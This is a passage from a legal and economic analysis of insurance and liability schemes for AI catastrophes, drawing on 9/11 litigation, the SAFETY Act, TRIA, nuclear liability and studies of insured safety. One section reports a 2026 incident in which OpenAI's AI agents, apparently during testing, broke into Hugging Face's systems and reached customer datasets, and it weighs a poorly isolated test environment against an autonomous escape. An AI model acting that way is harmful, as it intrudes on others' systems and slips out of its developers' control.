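The property insurers then sued the aviation defendants for about $5.5 billion. The leaseholders wanted $13.7 billion for losses they said insurance hadn't covered. All the claims together came to nearly $30 billion. Plaintiffs named more than thirty defendants because each defendant's insurance limit added to the total they could collect.

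The case tested several of the obstacles to subrogation:

- Duty: the airlines accepted that they owed a duty to their passengers but denied owing one to people on the ground. In 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled against them, partly because they controlled passenger screening and were best placed to prevent the harm. But he later held that American owed no duty over United's Flight 175, which hit the south tower.
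- The terrorists' crime: Hellerstein held that the airlines didn't need to foresee the exact method of attack. It was enough that a hijacking could foreseeably endanger people on the ground.
- Subrogation itself: in 2009 he ruled that New York law did not stop the insurers from pursuing their claims, as Bell (2009), in *Judge Allows 9/11 Insurers' Claims to Proceed*, reported.
- Recoverable losses: the bond dealer Cantor Fitzgerald lost 658 employees and claimed nearly $1 billion from American. The judge held that an employer can't recover business losses that result from its employees' deaths.

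The 2003 rulings assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. No trial ever decided whether the screening had been negligent.

In 2010 the parties settled 18 of the 21 remaining property cases. A retired judge, acting as mediator, proposed $1.2 billion, more than the defendants' last offer, for claims of $4.4 billion, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re: September 11 Property Damage Litigation* (2011). The plaintiffs recovered about 27 cents per dollar claimed, before interest, more than eight years after the attacks. Barry and Kwarta attribute the discount to the difficulty of proving liability and damages.

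The leaseholders were not part of the settlement and tried to block it, arguing that the liability limits created a fund that all claimants should share fairly. The appeals court disagreed because New York law lets an insurer settle with any claimants it chooses, in any order, as long as it acts in good faith. One security contractor, Huntleigh, used up its entire insurance on this settlement. A capped AI scheme without a rule for sharing the money could have the same problem, with large insurers settling early and leaving little for small victims who claim later.

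The leaseholders' own claim also shrank, because the judge limited their damages to the $2.8 billion value of the leases and New York law subtracts insurance payments that cover the same loss. In 2013 he refused them a share of the insurers' $1.2 billion because insurance had already covered their losses (Sistrunk 2013, *WTC Developers Can't Recover More Funds From Insurers*). The defendants used rulings like these to settle the remaining claims, and the litigation ended in December 2017.

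This was a weak deterrent. Property insurers recovered about a quarter of their claims, and the money came from other insurers. The airlines could expect higher premiums afterwards, but insurers could hardly use those premiums to reward better passenger screening, because the federal government took over the screening.

When airlines chose their security arrangements before the September 11 attacks, they could not have known that Congress would cap their liability, but AI developers now know that it might do the same for them. A first-party backstop that relies on subrogation therefore disciplines developers only to the extent that Congress is willing, in the weeks after a disaster, to let an important industry be sued into bankruptcy.

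### Liability limits set in advance: the SAFETY Act

In 2002 Congress also offered a similar limit, in advance of any attack, to companies that sell anti-terrorism technology such as bomb scanners, software and guard services. The SAFETY Act, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security, protects sellers whose technology the department has approved.

The department decides how much liability insurance each approved seller must carry, and that amount is the most the seller can owe after an act of terrorism. Courts can't award punitive damages, and they must subtract from any award what victims receive from their own insurance. Courts also presume that a seller whose product passes a further review has a complete defence. Plaintiffs can overcome this only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in giving information to the department.

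Suppose an approved scanner misses a bomb that does $2 billion of damage. The victims' insurers pay $1.7 billion, leaving $300 million of uninsured losses. If the department required the seller to carry $100 million of insurance, the victims can recover at most $100 million in total. Their insurers appear to recover nothing, because they inherit the victims' claims and the Act removes the insured part of those claims. The Act therefore almost eliminates subrogation against the seller, and no public money replaces what the insurers would have recovered.

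CSIS suggests a federal qualification framework for AI like the SAFETY Act's. Government review could improve safety if developers had to pass demanding tests to qualify. But the case for limiting liability is weaker for an AI model than for an anti-terrorism scanner. The scanner's maker reduces a danger that terrorists create and might not sell the scanner without some protection, whereas an AI developer may create the danger itself. If its liability is capped at $100 million, the developer has almost no financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster once its model has qualified.

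### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026, that an AI agent system had broken into its systems, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible, according to Zick's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*. The breach reached five customer datasets but did not affect other models or software packages, according to SGGP's Vietnamese news report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

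A typical cyber policy would cover Hugging Face's costs for investigators, lawyers, system repairs and notices to affected customers, and perhaps its lost income. If these losses came to $6 million and the policy had a $1 million retention, the insurer would pay $5 million and could try to recover it from OpenAI.

In late July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full public record of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The $100 million does not measure an insured loss, so an insurer could not claim it through subrogation.

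The insurer's case would avoid some of the airline plaintiffs' difficulties. No outside criminal came between OpenAI and the damage. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that a California law, AB 316, also bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. The state's anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer system sue for compensation, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed, which could help the insurer with the rule against recovering purely economic loss. But that law applies to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and OpenAI could reply that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

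The insurer could also sue for negligence. OpenAI would more likely have to pay if the cause was a badly configured test than if it was an escape nobody could have predicted. Some security researchers blame the incident on OpenAI's failure to isolate its test environment properly, which is the sort of ordinary mistake an insurer would hope to prove. The Next Web, by contrast, suggests that OpenAI would owe "an apology rather than a fund" for such a mistake, whereas an autonomous escape would be a new problem for the whole field.

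Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face was "a tiny startup" of about 200 people with neither the legal resources nor the will to sue (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Subrogation helps such victims because an insurer has lawyers and no partnership with OpenAI to protect. But if Hugging Face released OpenAI from all claims in exchange for computing power without its insurer's consent, it could destroy the insurer's right to recover from OpenAI.

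Hugging Face had taken no legal action by about October 1, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*, which also notes that Nvidia had acquired the company in early September. An insurer could settle with OpenAI privately, so a claim might never become public. The public cases came from others:

- In August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to OpenAI, as the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced.
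- On September 29 a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. It did not ask for damages. Constantin cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.
- On November 16 California sued, seeking changes to OpenAI's business practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

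OpenAI called the non-profit's suit completely without merit. It also said California appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

None of these actions would repay an insurer, but evidence from them could help one sue for negligence. California calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). If the state produces evidence of that in court, an insurer could use much of it.

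### When the state insures both sides

Some insurers were on both sides of the 2010 airline settlement. The leaseholders cited this as a sign of collusion, but the court accepted the mediator's account that the parties had bargained hard and in good faith. A government that backs both victims' insurance and developers' liability would have the same conflict on a much larger scale.

In the factory disaster, the state pays $89 billion of the $100 billion loss through the factories' insurers. The factories and their insurers then sue the AI company, which has $20 billion in assets and $10 billion of private liability insurance above a $1 billion retention. TRIA gives the US government a right of subrogation for what it pays, so we assume that the state, the factories and their insurers share whatever the lawsuit recovers in proportion to what each paid. We also assume that the court finds the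 company liable for the full $100 billion.

| Who finally bears the $100 billion | No lawsuit | Lawsuit, and the state backs only the factories' insurers | Lawsuit, and the state also backs the AI company's liability insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | $1 billion | $0.7 billion | nothing |
| Factories' insurers | $10 billion | $7 billion | nothing |
| AI company | nothing | $20 billion | $1 billion |
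| AI company's liability insurer | nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| The state | $89 billion | $62.3 billion | $89 billion |

(The table leaves out legal costs and premiums.)

When the state backs only the factories' insurers, the lawsuit recovers $30 billion and the state gets $26.7 billion of it. When it backs both sides, it pays the claimants $89 billion as the AI company's reinsurer and receives the same amount back as the factories' reinsurer, so it gains nothing on net from the lawsuit. The lawsuit only shifts $11 billion of losses from the factories and their insurers to the AI company and its insurer. If each side spends $1 billion on lawyers, shifting those losses costs $2 billion.

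The second promise costs the state the $26.7 billion it could otherwise have recovered. Of that, $19 billion protects the owners of the AI company and $7.7 billion goes to the factories and their insurers.

It also gives the state an awkward interest in how the case ends. The state would do best if the parties settled for $11 billion, because the AI company and its private insurer would pay all of it and the state would receive about $9.8 billion. The factories and their insurers would share the other $1.2 billion, although they are $11 billion out of pocket, so they would want to continue the case when the state wanted to settle.

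A law could prevent the circular payment by cancelling the state's claim against itself, leaving only the private losses for the courts. That would save legal fees, but the AI company would still pay $1 billion for a $100 billion disaster. The $20 billion in the table's middle column stays at risk only if the state declines to insure the company.

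## Who bears the premium and the subsidy

A legislature can decide who must pay an insurance premium, but not who ultimately bears the cost or who benefits from a subsidy. The subsidy may reach people who have never heard of the scheme.

### From the tower's owner to the bakery's customers

Where insurers charged for terrorism cover within a broader policy, the charge averaged between 2.3 and 2.8 per cent of the premium from 2023 to 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. That is about $100 of the bakery's $4,000 premium. In 2025, $1 million of terrorism cover cost an average of $27 in these broader policies and $554 in federally backed policies that cover only terrorism. Most buyers of the terrorism-only policies are high-risk organisations.

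If the tower's owner needs $500 million of cover, the yearly premium at those two rates is $13,500 or $277,000. Many American commercial leases make tenants pay the building's insurance in proportion to the space they rent. If the bakery on the ground floor rents 0.2 per cent of the tower, its share is $27 or $554. Even the larger share adds only about half a cent to the cost of each loaf if the bakery sells 100,000 loaves a year.

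The lease determines who pays the premium only until it expires. The bakery will then compare the full cost of staying, including insurance, with the cost of renting elsewhere. If this tower is unusually expensive to insure, the owner has to accept a lower basic rent or lose tenants, so the owner bears most of the premium. If every building in the city becomes more expensive to insure, tenants have fewer ways to avoid the cost. When Congress passed TRIA, it warned that a shortage of terrorism cover could "generate a dramatic increase in rents".

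Many owners go without terrorism cover. Excluding workers' compensation, 76 per cent of policies included it in 2025, but those policies accounted for only 41 per cent of property limits, down from 51 per cent a year earlier. Owners with more property to insure therefore seem more likely to decline it. After an attack, they would bear their own losses, and if they defaulted on their loans, their lenders would bear losses too. They could also pay for others' losses, because the surcharges that follow an attack apply even to businesses that declined terrorism cover.

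### How buyers and sellers share a charge on each use

An AI developer's insurer might charge the developer a premium for each factory that uses its software. The share of the premium that the factories bear depends on how much buyers and sellers respond to price, which economists measure with elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers cut their output when the price they receive falls by 1 per cent.

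In a competitive market, the division of a small charge follows a simple formula:

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose the software costs $100,000 a year, the premium is $10,000 per factory, the supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 0.5. Buyers bear 2/2.5, or 80 per cent, of the premium, so factories pay $108,000 and developers keep $98,000 after the premium. The 8 per cent rise in the price to buyers reduces purchases by 4 per cent, given the demand elasticity of 0.5. Developers receive 2 per cent less, which also reduces output by 4 per cent, given the supply elasticity of 2. Only this division of the $10,000 keeps purchases and output equal, and the formula is derived from that condition.

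If factories could easily return to older control systems, their demand elasticity might be 3. They would then bear only 40 per cent of the premium, and developers would bear the rest.

The factories pass on their $8,000 in the same way. If all their competitors use similar software, shoppers will probably bear most of the cost through higher prices. If foreign competitors don't use it, the factories cannot raise their prices much, so their owners and workers bear more of the cost. The developer's shareholders will probably bear most of the remaining $2,000, because sought-after engineers can leave if their pay falls. Many engineers own shares, however, so they would bear some of the cost as shareholders.

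A liability premium also differs from a tax because it buys something that customers may value. If the factories could count on the developer's insurer to pay for wrecked machines, they could reduce their own cover and pay more for the software. If that protection is worth the full $10,000 to them, the developer can raise the price by $10,000 without losing customers. But the premium may also cover a town that loses power when the machines fail, and the factories will not pay extra for the town's protection.

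### Why a fixed premium comes out of profits first

A few large companies supply most AI models, so developers may have more control over their prices than the formula assumes. Suppose a developer whose only cost is insurance can sell its software to 10,000 factories at $100,000 each, or to 8,000 factories at $120,000 each. Its insurer covers the first $30 billion of losses from a disaster that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so the pure premium is $300 million a year. The insurer can charge this as a single yearly sum or as $30,000 per factory.

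| Premium | Profit with 10,000 customers at $100,000 | Profit with 8,000 customers at $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $960 million |
| $300 million a year, whatever the sales | $700 million | $660 million |
| $30,000 per factory | $700 million | $720 million |

The fixed premium reduces profit by the same amount at either price, so $100,000 remains the more profitable price and shareholders bear the whole cost at first. The charge per factory makes $120,000 more profitable. The factories that keep the software then pay $20,000 more each, and 2,000 stop using it.

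Over several years, a fixed premium can also raise prices for customers. Investors who expect lower profits may fund fewer new models, and small companies may not enter the market. A $300 million premium works out to $30,000 per customer for a developer with 10,000 customers and $300,000 per customer for one with 1,000. If the fixed charge leaves only two or three large developers in business, they may be able to raise prices.

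Trout's proposed fee for each training run would work much like a fixed premium. Once a developer has trained a model and paid the fee, it has no reason to change its price because of the fee. The fee matters when the developer decides whether to train the next model.

### The value of a free public layer

Suppose a disaster with a 1 per cent yearly chance would cost $100 billion. Private insurers and an industry pool cover the first $30 billion, and the government promises to pay the rest without charging for the promise. The expected cost of that promise is:

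1% × ($100 billion − $30 billion) = $700 million a year

This is a subsidy even in years when the government pays nothing. Legislators can easily overlook it because it doesn't appear as spending until a disaster happens.

A private insurer would charge more than $700 million, because it would need to hold capital to pay the claims. If investors wanted an extra 4 per cent a year for putting $70 billion at risk, the price would rise by $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion. A government can borrow after the disaster, so it doesn't need to set aside $70 billion beforehand. But taxpayers would still carry the risk of a sudden $70 billion bill, perhaps when the same disaster had reduced their incomes.

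The estimate also depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. The promise would cost $70 million a year if the yearly probability were 0.1 per cent, and $2.1 billion if it were 3 per cent.

### Who receives the $700 million

If the law would otherwise require the developer to buy the full $100 billion of cover, the free layer saves it the whole $700 million. The developer may pass some of this saving on to its customers through lower prices.

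Without such a law, the owners and the victims share the benefit, as they did when the state backed the AI company's liability in the factory disaster. If the developer has $20 billion in assets to lose, then each year $200 million protects its owners and $500 million protects victims who would otherwise have gone unpaid.

If the government instead backs the factories' own policies, and nobody recovers anything from the developer, the free layer is worth $70,000 a year to each of the 10,000 factories. A factory receives this benefit only if it uses the software, so more factories will want the software and the developer can charge more for it. If the factories and the developer shared the benefit in the same 80 to 20 proportion as the premium above, each factory would keep $56,000 a year and the developer would gain $14,000 per factory. A scheme that insures only customers can therefore subsidise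 the developer as well.

The choice between first-party and liability cover matters much more for bystanders. Government support for the town's own insurance against power cuts makes it cheaper to live and do business there, while support for cover of the developer's liability to the town makes the software cheaper to sell.

| Free public layer behind | Who benefits first | Who else may benefit | What the subsidy encourages |
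|---|---|---|---|
| Building owners' terrorism cover | Owners of exposed buildings | Their tenants and lenders | Building near likely targets |
| Factories' cover for AI failures | Factories that use the software | The developer, through higher demand | Deploying AI |
| Bystanders' own cover | Households and businesses near the factories | Local landowners | Living and working near the danger |
| The developer's liability cover | The developer's owners, and victims who would have gone unpaid | Customers, through lower prices | Developing and deploying AI |

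A subsidy can lead people to do things that cost society more than they are worth. Suppose a property company can build beside a famous landmark or across town. The landmark site would bring in $300,000 a year more in rent but add $500,000 to the expected yearly loss from terrorism. A company that paid the full cost would build across town. If free public insurance covers 70 per cent of the added loss, the company pays only $150,000 of it and gains $150,000 a year by building beside the landmark, while society loses $200,000 a year.

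This probably makes little difference to an ordinary shop or warehouse, since terrorism premiums are so small. The broker Aon told the U.S. Department of the Treasury that TRIA has reduced the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80 per cent. Aon sells insurance and supports the programme, and part of the fall may reflect the market's recovery from the shock of 2001. Even if the estimate is right and applies to the average policy, cover that costs $27 today would cost only about $135 without TRIA.

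For AI the sums could be much larger, and a free layer can keep harmful software on sale just as an underpriced premium can. Suppose the factory software has $1 billion of expected losses and brings in $900 million a year after ordinary costs. The developer pays $300 million for the lower layers and keeps $600 million, although society loses $100 million a year on balance. If the software brought in $1.2 billion, the developer would sell it with or without the subsidy, which would mainly enrich the developer's owners and customers.

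A free catastrophe layer is a poor way to subsidise AI development because it gives the most to the most dangerous products. A developer with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing the disaster receives $700 million a year, compared with $70 million for one whose equally useful software has a 0.1 per cent chance. Supporters could argue that developers would produce too little without a subsidy, because AI benefits many people who never pay for it. They may be right, but a research grant or tax credit would subsidise development without rewarding danger in this way.

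### The nuclear subsidy

The Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, provides a historical comparison. *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of the Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), estimated what this limit was worth to a new nuclear plant. It defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for the roughly $10 billion of cover that the industry then had to provide.

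The Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1 per cent of the levelized cost of nuclear electricity, meaning the lowest price at which a plant pays for itself over its lifetime. A subsidy ten times as large would still be only about 1 per cent of that cost. The estimate combined a study of accident risks at a plant in Virginia with a model of the damage from an accident near Philadelphia, and the office warned readers not to treat it as precise.

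Critics consider the subsidy much more important. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power as Taxpayer Patronage* places the cap on accident damages among the subsidies "of greatest importance to nuclear viability". Both views could be right. Very rare accidents can have a low expected cost, while investors still refuse to build a plant if one accident could ruin them and no insurer will sell enough cover. The liability limit would then be worth far more to investors than its expected cost to the public.

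At $600,000 each, the total for roughly a hundred reactors would be about $60 million a year, less than a tenth of the $700 million in the AI example. The difference is little evidence of which technology is more dangerous, because the 1 per cent chance in the AI example is invented. The nuclear estimate is at least based on engineering studies of how a reactor might fail, whereas a government pricing an AI backstop would have much less evidence to use.

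### Should the risk creator's customers pay?

The simplest fairness argument for charging the risk creator is that people who neither create a danger nor benefit from it should not have to pay for it. If faulty factory software could cut off a town's electricity, first-party insurance would make the residents pay premiums for protection from software they never chose. Liability insurance would put the cost on the developer and, through the developer's prices, on the factories that use the software and the people who buy their goods.

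Geistfeld, the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argues that strict liability for AI could nevertheless leave the people it protects worse off. He points out that liability insurance routinely pays for injuries that the victim's own insurance, such as health insurance, already covers. Customers pay for both policies, one directly and the other through the price of the product. They end up worse off unless strict liability prevents enough harm to make up for the extra cost.

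If a household robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring its owner and causing $50,000 in hospital bills, the expected cost is $50 a year. If health insurers need $1.20 in premiums for every dollar they pay out, the owner's health insurance costs $60 a year for this risk. Strict liability adds $100 to the yearly cost of the robot if liability insurers need $2 for every dollar they pay out, because they also pay for lawyers and investigations.

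- If health premiums stay the same, the owner pays $160 a year for both kinds of cover. Strict liability would have to prevent more than 62 per cent of the injuries to leave the owner better off than with health insurance alone.
- If the health insurer recovers its payments through subrogation and lowers its premiums, it may need only $10 to handle the claims. The owner pays $110 a year, and strict liability has to prevent about 45 per cent of the injuries.
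- If each injury also causes suffering worth $100,000 that no policy covers, preventing injuries is more valuable. Even with both policies at full price, strict liability then has to prevent only about 38 per cent of them.

Geistfeld's argument therefore depends on how much safer strict liability would make the product and on the cost of duplicated insurance. The argument is weaker for catastrophes than for everyday injuries, because most people with health insurance are already covered for a hospital bill, but few victims have private cover for the top $70 billion of a $100 billion disaster. It is also weaker for bystanders, who gain the right to compensation without buying the product.

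George Priest of Yale raised an objection about fairness in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987). Courts base part of an injured person's damages on lost income, but everyone pays the same price for the product, so poorer customers help insure the incomes of richer ones.

Suppose the injuries the robot causes also keep people off work for a year. Half the owners earn $30,000 and the other half earn $150,000. The average expected loss of income is $90 a year, so the manufacturer adds $90 to everyone's price. A lower-paid owner gets protection worth $30, and the other $60 pays for protecting higher-paid owners. If all the owners bought their own disability insurance, the lower-paid ones would pay about $30 and the higher-paid ones about $150.

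Priest also thought first-party insurance was the more efficient way to cover product risks, and that manufacturers should compensate customers only when they had been negligent. Hanson and Logue (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, reply that he wrongly assumed first-party insurers sort people well by the risks of the products they use. They argue that insurers "rarely and imperfectly" adjust premiums to reflect which products people buy, how many they buy and how carefully they use them.

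If one in ten members of a health plan owns the robot, the $60 cost per owner adds $6 to every member's premium. For every owner, nine members without a robot together pay $54 for the risk from someone else's robot. The owner pays only $6, so switching to a safer robot saves the owner almost nothing. First-party insurance can therefore be unfair too, and it weakens customers' demand for safer products. Hanson and Logue make an exception for car insurance, which may separate drivers by risk reasonably well.

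Logue, one of the two scholars, applies this reply to physical injuries from AI products such as self-driving cars and robots in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026). He proposes a federal scheme like workers' compensation, in which the manufacturers and businesses that deploy AI would pay fixed benefits without proof of fault. Fixed benefits could also reduce the transfer that worried Priest if they replaced only a limited amount of income.

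But Logue supports this scheme partly because individual injuries are largely independent of one another and therefore insurable. He opposes similar liability for losses on AI financial advice, because a market crash hits everyone at once. A single fault that wrecks 10,000 factories looks more like a crash than a set of independent injuries. His argument therefore gives weaker support for making companies insure against a catastrophe than for making them pay for individual injuries, but it is still a good reason to charge them for adding to the danger.

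The reply to Priest is also weaker for businesses than for households. A commercial insurer can inspect a factory and ask which software runs the machines. But some AI claims fall under ordinary policies that don't mention AI. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) calls this "silent" insurance. If insurers raise premiums for all their policyholders to pay these claims, a bakery that has never used AI helps to pay for one whose chatbot promises refunds it can't give.

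Charging whoever creates the risk seems fairest when the victims are bystanders. When the victims are customers, they pay either way, through the product's price or their own premiums, so the choice depends more on which kind of insurance costs less to run and prevents more harm.

### Developers outside the pool

A scheme that charges some developers gives an advantage to those it cannot reach. Suppose the government charges $70,000 for each of the 10,000 factories that use AI software, to raise the $700 million it needs for its layer. A foreign company outside the scheme offers equally risky software without the charge, and 4,000 factories switch to it.

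The government now collects only $420 million a year. If the members' software fails, the 6,000 remaining factories lose $60 billion. Private insurers and the pool cover $30 billion of that, and the government covers the rest. At a 1 per cent yearly chance of failure, the government's share has an expected cost of $300 million a year. If the government also protects the other 4,000 factories, it could face a $40 billion loss with no private cover beneath it, at an expected cost of $400 million a year. Its total expected cost would still be $700 million a year, $280 million more than it collects.

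The government could refuse to pay for damage caused by outsiders' software, but after a disaster it would find that promise hard to keep. It could also make the members pay for that damage, much as insured drivers in Britain help to fund compensation for people injured by uninsured ones. Member developers would then be charged for the mistakes of competitors they can't control, and the higher charge could drive still more customers to the outsiders.

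A better way to include foreign companies would be to require every developer that sells to domestic businesses to join the scheme, wherever it trains its models. The government could enforce this through the businesses that buy the software, since it can inspect and fine them. This works less well for bystanders harmed from abroad, because the developer may have sold nothing in the country.

Publishers of open-weight models release the numerical parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. A publisher that gives the weights away has no sales revenue from which to pay a premium, and may not know how many factories use them. A large fixed fee at release might stop a university from publishing a useful model, while a wealthy company could pay it.

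A charge on the cloud companies that host these models would reach many commercial users, but not a factory that runs a model on its own computers. It could also make the wrong party pay for the danger. If the factory removes the safeguards before installing the model, neither the cloud company nor the original publisher controls what happens next.

First-party cover has the practical advantage that the factory's insurer can pay for the damage whether the software came from a pool member, a foreign company or a free download. The insurer could also charge the factory more for riskier software, if it knew which software was riskier. But the cost would still fall on the factory and its customers. The foreign developer or the publisher of the free software would pay only if it lost sales or somebody could successfully sue it.

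## Evidence on whether insurance makes risk creators safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance for AI developers expect an insurer that must pay for harm to inspect its policyholders, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. They also expect these measures to prevent more harm than the insurance causes by making developers less careful. Insurers of fuel tanks, cars, anaesthetists, nuclear plants and computer networks have had years to do these things, and researchers have tried to measure the effect.

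### The claim and its critics

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue gave the claim its best-known form in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that in some fields private insurers could create better incentives for safety than the government, because insurers are better at collecting and using information. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they explain that once a customer has paid the premium, every accident avoided saves the insurer money. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers from competitors. An insurer also loses money if it misjudges a danger, while a government agency that makes the same mistake doesn't pay for the harm.

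Insurers can do more than adjust premiums. Pollution underwriters send engineers to examine landfills, and product liability insurers review designs and quality controls. Car insurers often give a 20 per cent discount for a transmitter that helps recover a stolen car. If thieves can't tell which cars have one, each transmitter also protects other people's cars. An insurer that covers many of those cars has a reason to pay for this wider protection, while an individual driver has little.

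Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of what insurers do to reduce risk only offsets risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose a town's uninsured bakeries have ten fires a year. After the owners buy insurance, they become careless and the number rises to fourteen. The insurers then start inspections, which bring it down to twelve. The insurers can truthfully say that their inspections prevent two fires a year, but the town still has two more than it did before anyone bought insurance.

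Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer spends heavily on teaching bakeries to prevent fires, a competitor that spent nothing can offer the now safer bakeries a lower price. This argument fits Swiss evidence, cited by Trout, that insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses. A liability insurer can also save money by reducing lawsuits instead of harm. Research on insurance against discrimination claims found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did much less to promote a fair workplace.

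Trout tries to work out when each side is right, starting with the policyholder's incentives before it buys cover. If a company already expects to pay for all the harm it does and judges the risk correctly, an insurer has nothing to correct. Trout sees the most room for improvement in rare, enormous accidents that harm third parties, because customers are less likely to punish the company for them and managers tend to underestimate their risk.

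The size of that improvement depends on the insurer and the policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones, and nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals. Strict liability helps because it leaves less to dispute in court. Insurers do badly with harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos disease, because the careless policyholder may no longer exist when the claims arrive.

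Researchers have rarely been able to compare similar companies with and without insurance, which would be the ideal study. Most studies compare one kind of cover with another, or examine cover introduced together with a new law.

### Fuel tanks, oil wells and workplaces

American filling stations keep petrol in buried tanks, and a leak can contaminate groundwater for years before anyone notices. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required most owners to show that they could pay for a leak, typically up to $1 million. Many small owners couldn't find affordable insurance, so most states set up funds to pay on their behalf. Michigan financed its fund with a charge of seven-eighths of a cent on every gallon of fuel, whether the fuel came from a rusting old tank or a new one with double walls.

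Claims overwhelmed the fund, and in 1995 Michigan closed it to new ones. Owners then had to buy private insurance, at premiums that depended on the tank's age, construction and leak-detection equipment. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared fourteen years of records from individual sites in Michigan with records from states, such as Illinois, that kept their funds. They estimate that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, and saved more than $400 million, roughly $130,000 per leak avoided.

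The main reason was that owners closed or replaced old tanks sooner. Suppose an old tank has a 4 per cent chance of leaking each year, a new one has a 1 per cent chance, and a leak costs $130,000. The pure premium is $5,200 a year for the old tank and $1,300 for the new one, so a $30,000 replacement would pay for itself in less than eight years. Under a charge per gallon, replacing the tank would not lower the owner's insurance costs.

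Some of the fall in reported leaks could be due to owners reporting fewer of the leaks they had. An owner whose state fund pays for the clean-up has good reason to report a leak, while a privately insured owner may fear a higher premium. Federal rules limit this problem by requiring owners to check for contamination when they remove a tank. The result also comes largely from one state, which may have changed other policies when its fund ran out of money.

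The study is good evidence that a flat charge can cause many accidents that a risk-priced premium would prevent, which matters for any backstop. Because it compares two kinds of cover, it can't show whether insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance. But tank risk was easy to price. Insurers could ask how old a tank was and what it was made of, and they could use thousands of past leaks to estimate how much those things mattered.

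Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) comes closer to comparing companies with and without financial backing. Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds, under which another company promises to pay for damage if the producer doesn't. The rule took effect at different times for different producers, so Boomhower could compare those already covered with those not yet covered. Roughly one producer in twenty left the business almost immediately. These producers were mostly small and had worse environmental records, and pollution fell.

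This supports the view that judgment-proof companies take too many risks, but it is weaker evidence that insurers are effective inspectors. A company that pays out on a bond can demand the money back from the producer, so the producer stays exposed to the loss, whereas liability insurance removes that exposure. Much of the improvement in Texas also came from small, careless producers leaving, and that effect would be less useful in an industry with a handful of very large developers.

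In workers' compensation, the risk creator is the employer. Ben-Shahar and Logue report some direct evidence that basing premiums on past claims improved workplace safety, especially at larger companies. Size matters because insurers use a company's past accidents to judge how safe it is. If 1 worker in 100 is seriously injured each year, a company with 10,000 workers has about 100 injuries a year, and its insurer can soon tell whether it is safer than average. A company with ten workers has about one injury a decade. Catastrophes are so rare that even the largest AI developer would have too few for an insurer to judge its safety this way.

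### What happened when drivers stopped being liable

Sixteen US states adopted no-fault car insurance between 1971 and 1976. Under these laws, injured people claim on their own insurance and can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. The laws replaced part of the liability system with first-party insurance, while the dangerous activity, driving, stayed the same.

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect this to make driving more dangerous, at least in theory. A driver's own injury insurer saves money when the driver avoids crashes, which helps everyone else on the road. But it ignores injuries to other people, so it has a reason to favour a heavy vehicle that protects its driver, even if that vehicle is more likely to kill someone in a smaller car. A liability insurer would charge more for such a vehicle.

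Studies of road deaths disagree:

- David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss (2001) studied all the states from 1982 to 1994 and found significantly higher death rates under no-fault. They adjusted for the possibility that accident rates influenced which states adopted the laws.
- Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) used data from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault raised deaths by about 6 per cent, or 60 extra deaths a year in a state that would otherwise have 1,000.
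- David Loughran (2001), at RAND, compared trends in fatal accidents in states that did and didn't adopt no-fault, and found no detectable effect.
- James Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll (2010) reviewed the research for RAND. Trout cites their review for the conclusion that there is no conclusive evidence of more accidents.

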